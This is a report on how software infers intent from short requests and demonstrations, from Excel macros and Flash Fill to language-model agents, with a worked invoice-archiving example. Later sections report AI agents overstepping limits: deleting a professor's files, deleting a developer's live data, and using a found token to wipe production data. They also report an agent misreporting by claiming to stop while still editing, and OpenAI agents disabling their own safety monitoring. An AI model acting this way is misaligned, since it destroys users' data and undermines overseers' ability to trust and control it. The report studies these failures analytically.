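# Inferring intent from brief requests and catching an agent's misreadings

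## Background: from recorded macros to agents that take short instructions

Intent inference is the step in which software uses a short request or a single demonstration to work out which procedure its user wants. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s as part of end-user programming, in which people who are not programmers automate tasks for their own use. Interest has grown again with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by acting on files, websites or other software. The request "clean up my downloads" fits many different procedures, as did a macro recorded in 1985, but the software will run only one of them.

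In the *Foreword* to *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 collection of the field's early work, Kay described the difficulty. He wrote that a system that learns from examples has to infer the user's intent and generalize it, and that people have a very large range of intents.

### Ways to instruct software without programming it

People can record a task, give examples of the result, or say in words what they want.

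Recording is the oldest approach in everyday use. A macro recorder records a user's actions and replays them with little or no generalisation. Someone who copies cells A1 to A15 of a spreadsheet every month can record the copying once and then replay it with one command. Allen Cypher, who edited the collection, called such tools "too literal" in its introduction. If a new employee extends the list to A16, the macro still copies only fifteen rows. If the icons on a screen have moved, replaying a recorded drag of the file "May Advertisement" onto a backup disk may instead drop "Phone Numbers" into the "Price List" folder.

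Programming by demonstration starts from the same recording, but the system infers a reusable procedure from it, such as copying every row above the one labelled "Total", however many there are. Generalisation is the step from the cases shown or named to all the cases the procedure will cover. Myers, Smith and colleagues, who compiled the collection's glossary, call it the primary challenge for such systems and allow for either the user or the software to do it.

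Inferring intent is hard because even one mouse selection can have many meanings. In Cypher's example, a user highlights "Re: meeting next week" in an e-mail. The user may want the subject of the message, the first four words of the subject, everything on the third line except its first word, any subject that begins with "Re:", any subject about next week's meeting, or something else. Each of these is a reading, one specific procedure that a request or demonstration could stand for, and the recording is the same for all of them. Machine-learning researchers use the term "version space" for the set of readings still consistent with what the user has said or shown. A misreading is a reading that the agent acts on but the user did not mean.

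In programming by example, the user gives inputs with the desired outputs, and the system finds a program that fits them. Flash Fill, in Microsoft Excel since the 2013 version, works this way. The user types 123-45-6789 next to a cell that holds 123456789, and Flash Fill reformats the rest of the column. Gantenbein, in *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, quotes its inventor, Sumit Gulwani, on a case where one example is ambiguous. Someone turns "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R." The R could be the initial of either name, so two programs fit the example. Given "Ada Lovelace", one would write "Lovelace, A." and the other "Lovelace, L."

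The term "by example" comes from early systems that tried to build whole programs from pairs of inputs and outputs, and "by demonstration" comes from later ones that recorded the user's operations. By 1999, people used both terms for both approaches, according to Aoki's *A Survey of Demonstrational User Interfaces*. The distinction is still useful because a demonstration contains the steps, while an example contains only the result. According to Maulsby and Turransky's *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology*, Dana Angluin and C. H. Smith proved in 1983 that a system can learn some concepts from demonstrations of an algorithm but not from input-output pairs alone.

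Describing a task in words requires no recording or examples, but people often know how to do a task without being able to describe it. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe the "muscle memory" people have for routine web tasks and the effort of putting it into a prompt. They built a web agent that learns from demonstrations and had 12 participants do three tasks by demonstration, by prompt, and by assembling a workflow by hand. Participants preferred demonstration for exploratory tasks whose goals were hard to state. Because the study was small and run by the system's own designers, it is better evidence of why prompts are hard to write than of how much better demonstration is. A request is underspecified when it can be read in more than one way, even in context.

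### From Pygmalion to language-model agents

David Canfield Smith wrote Pygmalion, the first system for programming by demonstration, in 1975. Programmers used it to build a program by working through it on actual values. The system inferred nothing, so, as Aoki explains, the user had to specify the program at the right level of abstraction. The phrase "programming by demonstration" dates from 1978, according to Maulsby and Turransky's chronology, and the text editor EMACS had a built-in macro recorder by 1980. Later in the 1980s, the recorders QuicKeys and Tempo II worked across applications and let users pick a menu item by name as well as by position.

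Research systems meanwhile differed in whether the user or the program did the generalising. In SmallStar (1984), which Dan Halbert made for the Xerox Star office computer, the user recorded a task and then chose from a list how the program should find each object next time. *Characterizing PBD Systems*, by Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, groups it with Pygmalion and three other systems that leave all the generalising to the user. Peridot (1986), Brad Myers's tool for drawing interface components, used rules to guess what the user intended. If the user drew a rectangle roughly in the middle of another, Peridot guessed that it should be centred and displayed a question asking whether to apply that rule. Eager (1990) detected repeated actions and offered to complete the task.

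By Myers's test, a system infers if it can act wrongly even when the user has made no mistake. Peridot can, but SmallStar cannot, bugs aside, because it does only what the user has specified, which leaves every decision to the user. The macro that filed the phone numbers with the price lists is like SmallStar, so the mishap was the user's own fault for replaying it after the icons had moved. That is harsh, but the user did make the decision. An agent that takes requests in plain language is like Peridot, because it can move the wrong files even when the user's request was sensible and contained no mistake.

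Sixteen people came to the first workshop on programming by example, at Apple in March 1992. In the book that grew out of it, Kay observed that macro tools and scripting languages had spread everywhere but that real programming by example had not arrived. Tessa Lau, who built such systems, later examined why users did not adopt them.

Flash Fill did reach a mass audience. Gulwani took up the problem after a flight in December 2009, when a businesswoman in the next seat asked how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names and Gulwani had no answer. According to Gantenbein, Flash Fill generates millions of small programs of 10 to 20 lines that might do a given task, then uses machine learning to rank them and picks the most likely one. The team wanted one example to be enough in most cases, and almost never more than two or three. Ranking does not remove the ambiguity, since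 the rejected program for "Rashid, R." fits the example as well as the chosen one.

Language models changed what software could take as input and how well it coped with change. Earlier web tools such as CoScripter relied mostly on hand-written rules and, as Li and colleagues note, struggled when a site altered its pages. An agent built on a language model can look for a checkout button that has moved. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) announced an agent of this kind for people who do not write code. The user gives Claude, the company's AI model, access to a folder and a task in plain language, such as sorting and renaming downloaded files. Claude then plans the steps and works through them. Anthropic warns in the announcement that Claude can delete files if instructed to, and that "there's always some chance that Claude might misinterpret your instructions".

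Demonstrations have since returned as a supplement to written requests. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested an agent on 85 Google Slides tasks, 43 with vague descriptions such as "make this slide look more professional" and 42 with precise ones. (Henry Lieberman wrote Tinker, one of the earliest demonstration systems, around 1980.) The agent passed 76.7% of the vague tasks with the description alone, 86.0% with a flat list of recorded steps added, and 90.7% when the list grouped the steps under named subgoals. Only the improvement from 76.7% to 90.7% was statistically significant, and it came from six tasks. No form of demonstration helped on the precise tasks.

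Xing and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help where the description leaves the procedure ambiguous. The result fits that conclusion, but it does not show that the agent got better at finding out what a particular user meant, because on the vague tasks the evaluator accepted any reasonable change, whatever values the agent chose. Some of the gain also came from showing the agent how to carry out requests it already understood. When asked to "add contact information to slide 3", the unaided agent tried to write into a text area that the slide did not have, and the demonstration supplied the keystrokes for making one.

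### Misreading, bungling and disobeying

That last case is a different kind of failure from a misreading, but the two are easy to confuse because the user sees only a bad result. An agent can misread what the user wants and carry out the wrong procedure flawlessly, understand the request but execute it badly, or understand it and knowingly go against it. This report is about misreading, which doesn't imply bad intent, since an agent can be trying to do exactly what its user wants and still be mistaken about what that is.

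In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. This was a clear failure of execution, since no sensible reading of "renumber" includes deletion, and asking Baude what he meant by the word would not have prevented it.

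In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of these episodes, broke an explicit constraint in 38.33%, wrote faulty code in 17.82%, and issued malformed commands or tool calls in 2.87%. An episode could carry more than one label. Tang and colleagues describe the misreadings as plausible ways of filling in an underspecified request. For example, a developer asks for pagination, wanting pages to click through, and gets infinite scrolling. They traced 44.10% of the misread episodes to a gap in the developer's instruction.

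The 38.33% counts episodes in which an agent broke a rule, whether or not it did so knowingly. The logs show the rule and the breach, but most of these episodes were recorded only as a failure to follow an instruction, which leaves open what happened inside the agent. The 26.95% doesn't measure how often agents misread people, because an episode entered the data only if the developer objected in the conversation. Misreadings that nobody noticed, or that someone fixed by hand without comment, are missing.

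### The invoice example

Suppose a user keeps 240 invoices in a folder and writes to an agent, "move the old invoices to the archive". The word "old" has at least three sensible readings. It could mean the invoices dated before this year (180 files), those marked paid (195 files), or those untouched for a year (170 files).

| Readings that would move the file | Files |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 150 |
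| A and B only | 18 |
| A and C only | 8 |
| B and C only | 6 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 21 |
| C only | 6 |
| None | 27 |
| Total | 240 |

(Twelve invoices have lain untouched for a year and yet carry a date in this one. The user drew them up well in advance.)

The three readings agree on 177 files, 150 that all of them would move and 27 that none would. They disagree on the other 63. The totals obscure how much the readings differ. B moves only 15 more files than A, but the two disagree on 39. Suppose the user meant A and the agent acts on B. Of the 195 files it archives, 168 belong there, so a quick look inside the archive would probably reassure the user. But the agent has also archived 27 of this year's invoices and left out 12 unpaid invoices from earlier years.

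A distinguishing case is a concrete item that the agent would treat differently under two surviving readings. A paid invoice from this year is one, because the agent would move it under B but not under A. A preview shows what the agent will do before it does it; here it might be a list of the 195 file names. A confirmation is a point where the agent stops until the user approves. Repair means undoing the effects of a misreading and correcting the reading itself. In this example, that would mean taking the 27 invoices out of the archive, putting the 12 in, and making sure the agent judges "old" by invoice date the next time the user writes it.

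## List what the request could mean

The three readings of "old invoices" came from common sense, and another person might think of a fourth. Programming-by-example tools build such a list mechanically. They collect every program that fits the user's first example, discard the ones that later examples contradict, and rank the rest.

### How one example produces a set of readings

A tool can only consider programs it can express, so its designer starts by defining a small language. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the language behind the prototype of Flash Fill. Its central operator, SubStr, takes a piece of text, a start position and an end position, and returns the text between them. The language can specify a position by counting characters from either end of the text or by describing what is on each side, as in "just after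 the first hyphen".

Suppose a user types 706 next to the phone number 425-706-7709. The 706 starts after the fourth character, which is also just after the first hyphen and just before the second number. It ends after the seventh character, which is also just before the last hyphen and just after the second number. Any of the three descriptions of the start can be paired with any of the three descriptions of the end, which gives nine programs that all return 706.

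The programs' outputs no longer match when the format changes. The table shows what four programs do with other phone numbers from Gulwani's examples. The assumption here is that the user wants the three digits before the last four.

| Program | 425-706-7709 | (425)-706-7709 | 510.220.5586 | 745-8139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth to seventh characters | 706 | )-7 | 220 | 813 |
| Text between the first and last hyphens | 706 | 706 | no result | no result |
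| Second number | 706 | 706 | 220 | 8139 |
| Second-to-last run of letters or digits | 706 | 706 | 220 | 745 |

Only the last program is always right, but the first example gives no reason to prefer it. If the user next corrected the second phone number, that would rule out one wrong program. Correcting 745-8139 instead would rule out all three, because each gives a different output from the right program for that number.

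A real tool has far more than three descriptions for each position, and most outputs have several pieces. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues put the number of programs that can fit a user's examples as high as 10^30.

### Storing the set

A computer can store the parts that 10^30 programs share, though it could never write out the programs one by one. For example, 1,000 descriptions of a start position and 1,000 of an end position combine into a million programs, but the tool needs to keep only the 2,000 descriptions.

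Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, turned this into a general method. They built SMARTedit, a text editor that learned repetitive edits from demonstrations. It compared the text and the cursor before and after each action and ignored the keystrokes in between, so a typo that the user had already corrected did no harm. Version space algebra assembles a large version space out of small ones, mainly with two operations:

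- A union pools different kinds of reading. If a user moves the cursor, the destination might be a certain row and column, a certain number of characters further on, or the next occurrence of some word. SMARTedit kept a small version space for each kind and took their union.
- A join pairs every member of one version space with every member of another. SMARTedit joined rows with columns to get places in the text, and joined a first action with a second to get a two-step program.

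A union of two spaces with 1,000 members each has at most 2,000 members, while their join can have a million. A union needs as much storage as its two spaces combined, plus a small constant. So does an independent join, in which any member of one space that fits its examples also fits with any such member of the other. Some joins aren't independent, because steps that look fine alone can make no sense together, as when a program pastes before it has cut anything. The designer can then store every valid pair, which in the worst case takes space proportional to the product of the two spaces' sizes, or store the spaces separately and accept some nonsensical programs in the set.

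Gulwani applied the same idea to whole outputs. There are 2,048 ways to cut a 12-character phone number into consecutive pieces, but it contains only 78 different stretches of text. For each stretch, the tool stores all the ways to produce it, either by copying from the input or by inserting it as fixed text. Any chain of stretches that runs from the first character to the last is then a program. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) measured the saving on more than 50 tasks that also involved table lookups. The stored structure had 600 symbols on average and typically represented 10^20 expressions.

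When the user gives a second example, the tool builds a set for it too and keeps the overlap. If there is no overlap, an example may contain a mistake, but often the data comes in several formats. The tool then sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that distinguishes them. In one of Gulwani's tasks, phone numbers with three groups of digits keep their own area code, and those with two get 425 in front.

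The list is complete only for meanings that the designer's language can express. Gulwani's prototype did not include a calendar, so it could not turn a date into a day of the week, however many examples the user typed. Similarly, an invoice-sorting tool whose language covered dates but not payments could not find reading B. It would keep looking for a rule about dates, no matter how many paid invoices the user showed it.

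### Ranking what is left

In principle, the user could keep adding examples until only good readings survive. Lau and colleagues cite a bound from learning theory on how many examples would be enough:

m > (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

|H| is the number of readings at the start, ε is the share of future cases that a surviving reading may get wrong, and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. For 10^30 readings, an error of at most 10% and a risk of 5%, the bound is 721 examples, far more than anyone will type to reformat a column. Gulwani's prototype needed no more than four rounds of interaction on any of its test tasks. It could need so few because the bound covers the worst case, while users mostly want ordinary things. A tool that tries ordinary programs first will usually be right long before it has ruled out the strange ones.

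The prototype ranked programs by preferences that Gulwani wrote by hand. It ranked programs higher if they had fewer pieces, located positions by landmarks rather than by counting, and used broad classes of characters rather than narrow ones. It also ranked copying from the input above typing fixed text, because fixed text in an output rarely happens to occur in the input too. Gulwani admitted that some of these choices were subjective but found they worked well.

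They can also go wrong in ways no person would. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar tool that learned from one example, "Richard Feynman" turned into "Mr Feynman". Its ranking penalised fixed text, so it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard". Given "Stephen Wolfram", it produced "Ms Wolfram".

SMARTedit assigned a probability to each reading and added up the probabilities of all the readings that led to the same action. In one demonstration, a user deleted the first comment from a web page's source code. The word "sample" came just before the comment, which began with the four characters <!--. For the next comment, SMARTedit gave the highest probability, 36%, to moving the cursor to just after the next "ample". The right action came second with 26%. Lau and colleagues had given the highest prior probability to search strings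 of five characters, the length of "ample", because those had seemed the most common. After the user corrected the mistake, SMARTedit gave the right action a probability of 93% on the third comment.

In tests, SMARTedit learned 18 of 30 editing tasks from one or two repetitions. One of the researchers gave the demonstrations, so a newcomer might have needed more. The worst case was a list of numbers that needed 19 repetitions out of 117. After two repetitions, the program was right on the third to the eighteenth. On the nineteenth, the data ran over the end of a row, and two readings that had agreed until then gave different results. SMARTedit ranked the wrong one higher. If that item had come early, three repetitions would have been enough.

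A wrong reading can also go unnoticed because it gives the right results on the data at hand. Ben Zorn, a colleague of Gulwani's, wanted to count visits to the pages in a "pictures" folder and gave the prototype a few examples. It filled in the column correctly. Gulwani then looked at the program and found that it selected web addresses with six slashes, which all the picture pages had and no other page did.

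If this was a misreading, it made no difference for that one spreadsheet. Gulwani argues that a tool need not narrow the set to a single program as long as the remaining programs give the same result for every row the user has. That argument doesn't apply to a rule the user means to keep. If someone adds a picture page one folder higher up, its address will have five slashes and the program will leave it out. Likewise, when a user asks an agent for a single clean-up, only the 63 disputed invoices matter, but a standing instruction to archive old invoices every month also covers invoices that do not exist yet.

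### The size principle

Besides ruling out readings, an example can make some of the remaining ones more likely than others, because a user who meant something else would probably have given different examples.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a number game. A hidden rule accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few that it accepts and has to say which others it would accept. Suppose the first number is 16. "Even numbers" fits, and so does "powers of two". There are 50 even numbers in the range but only 6 powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). If the examples are random draws from whatever the rule accepts, then 16 had a 1 in 50 chance of coming up under "even numbers" and a 1 in 6 chance under "powers of two". For n examples, the likelihood under a reading h that accepts |h| numbers is

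(1/|h|)^n

After 16 alone, this favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is more than 4,800 to 1, even though "even numbers" still fits all four. Under this size principle, each example that fits both readings shifts the odds further towards the smaller one, because four even numbers drawn at random are unlikely to all be powers of two.

Likelihood alone is not enough to choose the right rule. "Powers of two except 32" includes only five numbers, so after those four examples its likelihood is twice that of "powers of two". It is the worse guess only because it was implausible to begin with. Bayesian models account for this by multiplying the likelihood by a prior probability. In a teaching version of the game by the Gureckis Lab, a cognitive science group at New York University, the model includes 34 mathematical rules and 5,050 intervals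 such as 15 to 25. By default, it divides two thirds of the prior probability equally among the mathematical rules and spreads the rest over the intervals.

People's answers show a similar pattern. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) report the judgements of 20 players. After seeing only the number 16, they generalised to numbers that seemed vaguely similar. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they settled on powers of two, and after 16, 23, 19 and 20, they expected numbers near 20.

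The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and then reports which ones fit it, the examples can rule out readings but give no extra support to smaller ones. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested whether people make this distinction. People followed the size principle more often when they knew that the examples were drawn from the category in question, but still not consistently.

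The invoices show how little a few random examples may achieve. Suppose the user means B, the paid invoices, and demonstrates by dragging three of those 195 files, picked at random, into the archive. The chance that all three are among the 150 files that every reading would move is

(150/195) × (149/194) × (148/193) = 45%

In that case the demonstration rules out nothing. There is a 24% chance that it rules out one of the other readings and a 31% chance that it rules out both. Even with ten random files, there would be a 7% chance of ruling out neither.

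The size principle slightly favors the wrong readings here. If the readings start out equally likely and all three files are shared ones, C gets 40% because it covers the fewest files, A gets 34%, and B, which the user meant, gets 26%. The principle works well in the number game because one reading is eight times the size of the other. Readings of an everyday request often cover nearly the same number of items, and then the calculation adds little.

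### Pragmatic inference

People usually choose examples that they expect to get the point across, and listeners rely on this to work out what they mean. Linguists call such reasoning pragmatics. If someone says they ate some of the biscuits, you conclude that they left a few, because otherwise they would have said "all".

Pu and colleagues built this reasoning into a programming-by-example tool. Their method has three layers, where h is a reading, D is the examples, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

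- The literal listener, L0, treats all the readings that fit as equally likely. If k readings fit D, then L0(h given D) = 1/k for each of them.
- The pragmatic speaker, S1, models a user who prefers examples that would lead the literal listener to the right reading: S1(D given h) ∝ L0(h given D).
- The pragmatic listener, L1, works backwards from that user's choice: L1(h given D) ∝ S1(D given h).

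Their smallest illustration uses a row of four cells and a line that covers one or more neighbouring cells. The speaker reveals that the line covers the second and third cells. Four lines fit: one covers just those two cells, two extend one cell further to the left or right, and one fills the row. The literal listener gives each line a probability of 25%. The pragmatic listener gives the two-cell line 31%, the three-cell lines 28% and 21%, and the full row 19%. A speaker who meant the full row would more likely have revealed its ends.

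The advantage is small in this example, but it grows with more choices. Pu and colleagues next used a seven-by-seven grid with 17,976 possible patterns of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles. They asked 48 people to get two robots to reproduce ten patterns by placing symbols on an empty grid. After every symbol, the robot displayed its best guess. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. Several said they only had to mark the corners of a pattern for the pragmatic robot, but also had to place pebbles around the outside for the literal one.

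Some of this may come from having any sensible ranking, rather than from pragmatics. Pu and colleagues also wrote a simple ranking by hand and tested it with a simulated speaker. It needed 3.8 symbols on average, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic listener. The difference is modest, even though the simulated speaker chose its examples in exactly the way the pragmatic method assumes. The main advantage of the pragmatic method is that nobody has to devise the ranking.

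The human result also depends on the instructions. The researchers had asked people to place a few symbols strategically, which is what the model assumes they do. Someone recorded doing ordinary work is getting a job done and has no listener in mind. For the user who dragged three shared invoices into the archive, the pragmatic listener would give C 44%, A 37% and B only 19%, a lower share for B than under the size principle. B's share is low because a user who meant the paid invoices could have settled the question by dragging any one of the 21 files that only B would move, and probably would have. That inference is fair if the user was teaching carefully, but wrong if they dragged whatever was at the top of the folder.

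The same reasoning applies to words. A user who meant the paid invoices could have written "paid", which is as easy to type as "old" and much clearer, so their choice of "old" is some evidence against B. That evidence is weaker if the user never considered other words, perhaps because they have always called settled invoices "the old ones".

The exact calculation compares every program with every possible set of examples, which is feasible for 17,976 patterns but not for 10^30 programs. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023), Vaduguru, Fried and Pu approximated this calculation on small samples. They trained one small neural network to propose examples for a program and another to guess the program from examples. For each program, they sampled some candidate examples and some rival programs, applied the speaker formula to that sample, and kept the most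 informative example. They then trained both networks further on the examples they kept and repeated the process.

The task was to find regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Eleven people described 340 of them, giving up to ten examples for each and seeing the network's best guess after each example. The network trained on pragmatic examples found the right pattern 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the one trained on random examples. A network trained on examples written by people reached 59%, but the study was too small to distinguish that from 66%. So simulated speakers produced training data about as useful as real speakers did, at least for people who were deliberately trying to communicate a pattern.

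### How language models choose a reading

A language model that receives the request about invoices generates a response piece by piece, without building a version space. Its training determines which pieces are likely. In effect, its ranking comes from an enormous amount of text and later training on what people preferred, so no designer has to write down which programs are simple or which search strings are common.

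This is a great advantage for ordinary requests. A language model is unlikely to make the "Ms Wolfram" mistake, because its training text is full of titles in front of surnames. It also isn't limited to the small language a designer has defined. It can produce "paid" as a meaning of "old" even if nobody listed payment among the things a rule may refer to, and an agent can then open the invoices to see which are paid.

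In Vaduguru and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, found the right pattern only 7% of the time. This result is weak evidence about current models. The test also put GPT-3.5 at a disadvantage, because people had chosen the examples in response to other systems' guesses rather than its own.

The more lasting difference is that a language model doesn't keep a list of the readings it rejected. Flash Fill's prototype could highlight a cell when the surviving programs disagreed about it, because it stored them all. When the coding agent in Tang and colleagues' logs was asked for pagination and built infinite scrolling, nothing on the finished page showed that the request could have meant something else. A model may mention alternatives if it writes out its reasoning or the user asks for them, but that list may be incomplete.

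One remedy is to generate many answers and compare them. Vaduguru and colleagues drew 500 programs from their own networks for each set of examples, removed duplicates and any program that contradicted an example, and ranked the rest. The resulting list works like a version space, except that it may omit readings to which the network assigns low probability. In their tests, the right pattern was the best network's top guess in 66% of cases and in its top ten in 70%. In the cases where the top guess was never right, the other nine contained the right pattern only about one time in eight.

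An agent could do the same with the invoices by drafting several rules for "old", running each on the list of files without moving any, and comparing the results. That would reveal the 63 disputed files if the drafts included all three readings. But suppose the model reads "old" as "dated before this year" 95% of the time. Ten independent drafts would then all agree on that reading in 60% of cases, and the agent would find no ambiguity. The 95% reflects how people in general use the word, and a particular user may still mean the paid invoices even if most people would not.

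## Recognise the common kinds of misreading

Even an agent that interprets "old" correctly can misread the rest of the request. "Move the old invoices to the archive" doesn't specify which folders to search, whether to do this once or every month, or which folder the user calls the archive. The table lists eight common kinds of misreading, each with an example based on this request.

| Kind | What the agent might do |
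|---|---|
| Too literal | Move only the files with "old" in their names |
| Too broad in scope | Also move old quotes from the folder next door |
| Wrong stopping point | Stop after 100 files because the window lists 100 at a time |
| Wrong feature generalised | Watch the user drag three invoices, all for one client, and move everything for that client |
| Missing exception or condition | Move an old invoice that a customer is still disputing |
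| Wrong referent | Use the "Archive" folder on the shared drive instead of the user's own |
| Unstated constraint broken | Break the links from the accounts spreadsheet to the files |
| Permission assumed | Delete duplicate invoices along the way |

This is a working classification, and the kinds overlap. For example, an agent that deletes duplicates in a neighbouring folder misreads both scope (which items it acts on) and permission (what it does to them).

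### Absolute and relative macro recording

Macro recorders are too literal. Wyatt gives an example from Excel in *Relative References when Recording Macros*. The user selects cell B7, starts the recorder and presses the Down Arrow key, which moves the selection to B8. By default, Excel records "select B8" rather than the key press. If the user later selects E12 and replays the macro, the selection jumps to B8, although the user probably expected E13.

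Clicking Use Relative References before recording fixes this. Excel then stores "select the cell one row below the active one", which leads from E12 to E13. But suppose B8 always holds the month's total and the user wants to go there from anywhere in the sheet. If E12 is active, the relative macro goes to E13, whereas the absolute macro would have correctly gone to B8. The user pressed the same key in both cases, so the recording alone doesn't show which they meant.

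Microsoft's *How to record a macro using relative cell references in Excel* compares the two modes on a slightly longer task. The user selects C1, starts the recorder, types "test", copies the cell and pastes it into C3. To select the destination, the absolute macro uses `Range("C3").Select`, while the relative macro uses `ActiveCell.Offset(2,0).Range("A1").Select`, which selects the cell two rows below the active one. The table shows where the word ends up when the user replays each macro from different cells.

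| Active cell at the start | Absolute macro | Relative macro |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | C1 and C3 | C1 and C3 |
| F10 | F10 and C3 | F10 and F12 |
| C2 | C2 and C3 | C2 and C4 |

Even the absolute macro types the word into whichever cell is active, because the user selected C1 before starting the recorder. Replayed from F10, it types the word there but does the rest of the job in the original location. The last row shows what happens when the user starts one cell away from the right one. The absolute macro still fills C3, but the relative one pastes into C4 and replaces anything that was there.

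Users have to choose a mode before they demonstrate anything, and they can easily forget which one is on. In the older versions of Excel that Microsoft describes, the only sign of relative recording was that its button looked pressed in. Excel also didn't keep the setting from one session to the next. Switching modes affects only the steps that follow, as Wyatt points out, so a single macro can contain steps recorded in both modes. Neither mode helps a user who pressed Down Arrow to reach the next unpaid invoice, because the recorder stores where the selection moved, not what the cells contain.

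Recorders that store screen positions have the same problem at a lower level. They record a click on an icon as a click at, say, 400 pixels across and 300 down. If the icon moves, the click lands on whatever is there now, which is how the phone numbers in Cypher's example ended up among the price lists. A recorder can store the icon's name instead, but then the macro fails if someone renames the file.

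Agents can follow written rules too literally. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Flag the Stale Rule, Then Follow It Anyway* (2026), an AI-written summary of two preprints, describes tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an instruction file that no longer matched the code. The agent pointed out the mismatch in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Adding one instruction about which source takes priority raised the rate at which agents followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

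### Scope, stopping points, features and exceptions

The Excel recorder could also capture too much. If a user opened the Stop Recording toolbar during a recording, Excel added a line to the macro, which made the toolbar appear at every replay. The user had wanted the toolbar only to control the recorder. Microsoft advised users to open the macro's code and comment out the line by typing an apostrophe in front of it.

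An agent can overreach much further than a recorder because it can use any access it finds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) mentions a Claude-based agent in the code editor Cursor that was troubleshooting a staging environment (a test version of a live system). It found an infrastructure token, a kind of digital key, and reportedly deleted PocketOS's live data and backups. A recorder can include a step that the user performed but didn't mean to teach, whereas nobody had shown this agent how to delete the live data.

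A macro that copies fifteen rows stops too early once the list has sixteen. Eager, which offered to finish repetitive tasks, had to guess where the repetition should end and could not show the user its guess. Agents sometimes fail to stop at all. In the other preprint that Pipeline Mag summarises, researchers repeatedly asked agents to refactor code (tidy it without changing what it does) that was already clean. The agents wrote replies such as "The code is already well-refactored", yet many of the turns in which they claimed to stop still contained edits. The highest share was 71.7%, for Claude Opus 4.8 on one set of tests.

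These agents kept editing just after writing that no more changes were needed. The user's repeated requests could justify further edits, but the agents' stated reading was sensible and their edits contradicted it. A user who checked only the replies would have thought they had stopped.

SMARTedit generalised the wrong feature when it searched for "ample" instead of the characters that open a comment. The coding agent that built infinite scrolling in Tang and colleagues' logs made a similar mistake. It split up a long list but left out the pages.

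Exceptions cause trouble because they are rare, like the item that ran over the end of a row in SMARTedit's list of numbers. Suppose that customers are disputing 5 of the 240 invoices. If the user demonstrates with three invoices picked at random, the chance that none of the three is in dispute is

(235/240) × (234/239) × (233/238) = 94%

A written request has much the same weakness, because the user may not think of the disputed invoices while writing it. Claude Code's out-of-date instruction file belongs here as well as under "too literal". Whoever wrote its rules presumably meant them to apply only while they matched the code, but didn't say so.

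### Referents, constraints and permission

The macro that moved "Phone Numbers" instead of "May Advertisement" had the wrong referent, since it did the right thing to the wrong file. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a more serious case, in which the agent mistook a developer's home directory, which holds a user's personal files, for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. It then wrote "Sorry, typo". If that was accurate, the agent had the right folder in mind but wrote the wrong path, which would be a slip in execution and not a misreading. The apology is weak evidence, though, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of a mistake without access to its cause.

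Some constraints are so obvious that nobody states them. A user who replays the relative macro from C2 hasn't told Excel to preserve the contents of C4. William Baude, the law professor who wanted some pages renumbered, probably wouldn't have thought to tell Claude to keep the current syllabus.

Older tools could assume permission only mechanically. A keystroke recorder, for example, stores the Return key the user pressed to approve a deletion, so every replay approves the next deletion too. An agent can also assume permission when it interprets an instruction. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

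### Two accidents with deleted files

Baude's request on 4 November 2026 concerned an old set of lecture notes, according to Cross. Baude came back from lunch to find the current syllabus and a year of notes gone. Judged by its result, the accident broke an unstated constraint to leave everything else alone.

The cause is harder to classify, because the reports don't show whether Claude misread anything before the deletion. It may have confused the current files with the old notes, which would be a wrong referent, but that alone would not explain why it deleted anything. It may have made renumbered copies and then deleted what it took for leftovers, or it may have issued a faulty command. Cross notes that neither the model nor the interface is public. In an apology quoted by Tom's Hardware, Claude blamed "my own carelessness", which doesn't identify a cause.

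The other accident, in September 2026, is better documented. A developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the original working files unchanged. The first ten of eleven jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the files for testing.

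Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that an existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the developer's live files, and the script followed them and deleted files there. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 of those belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live project files.

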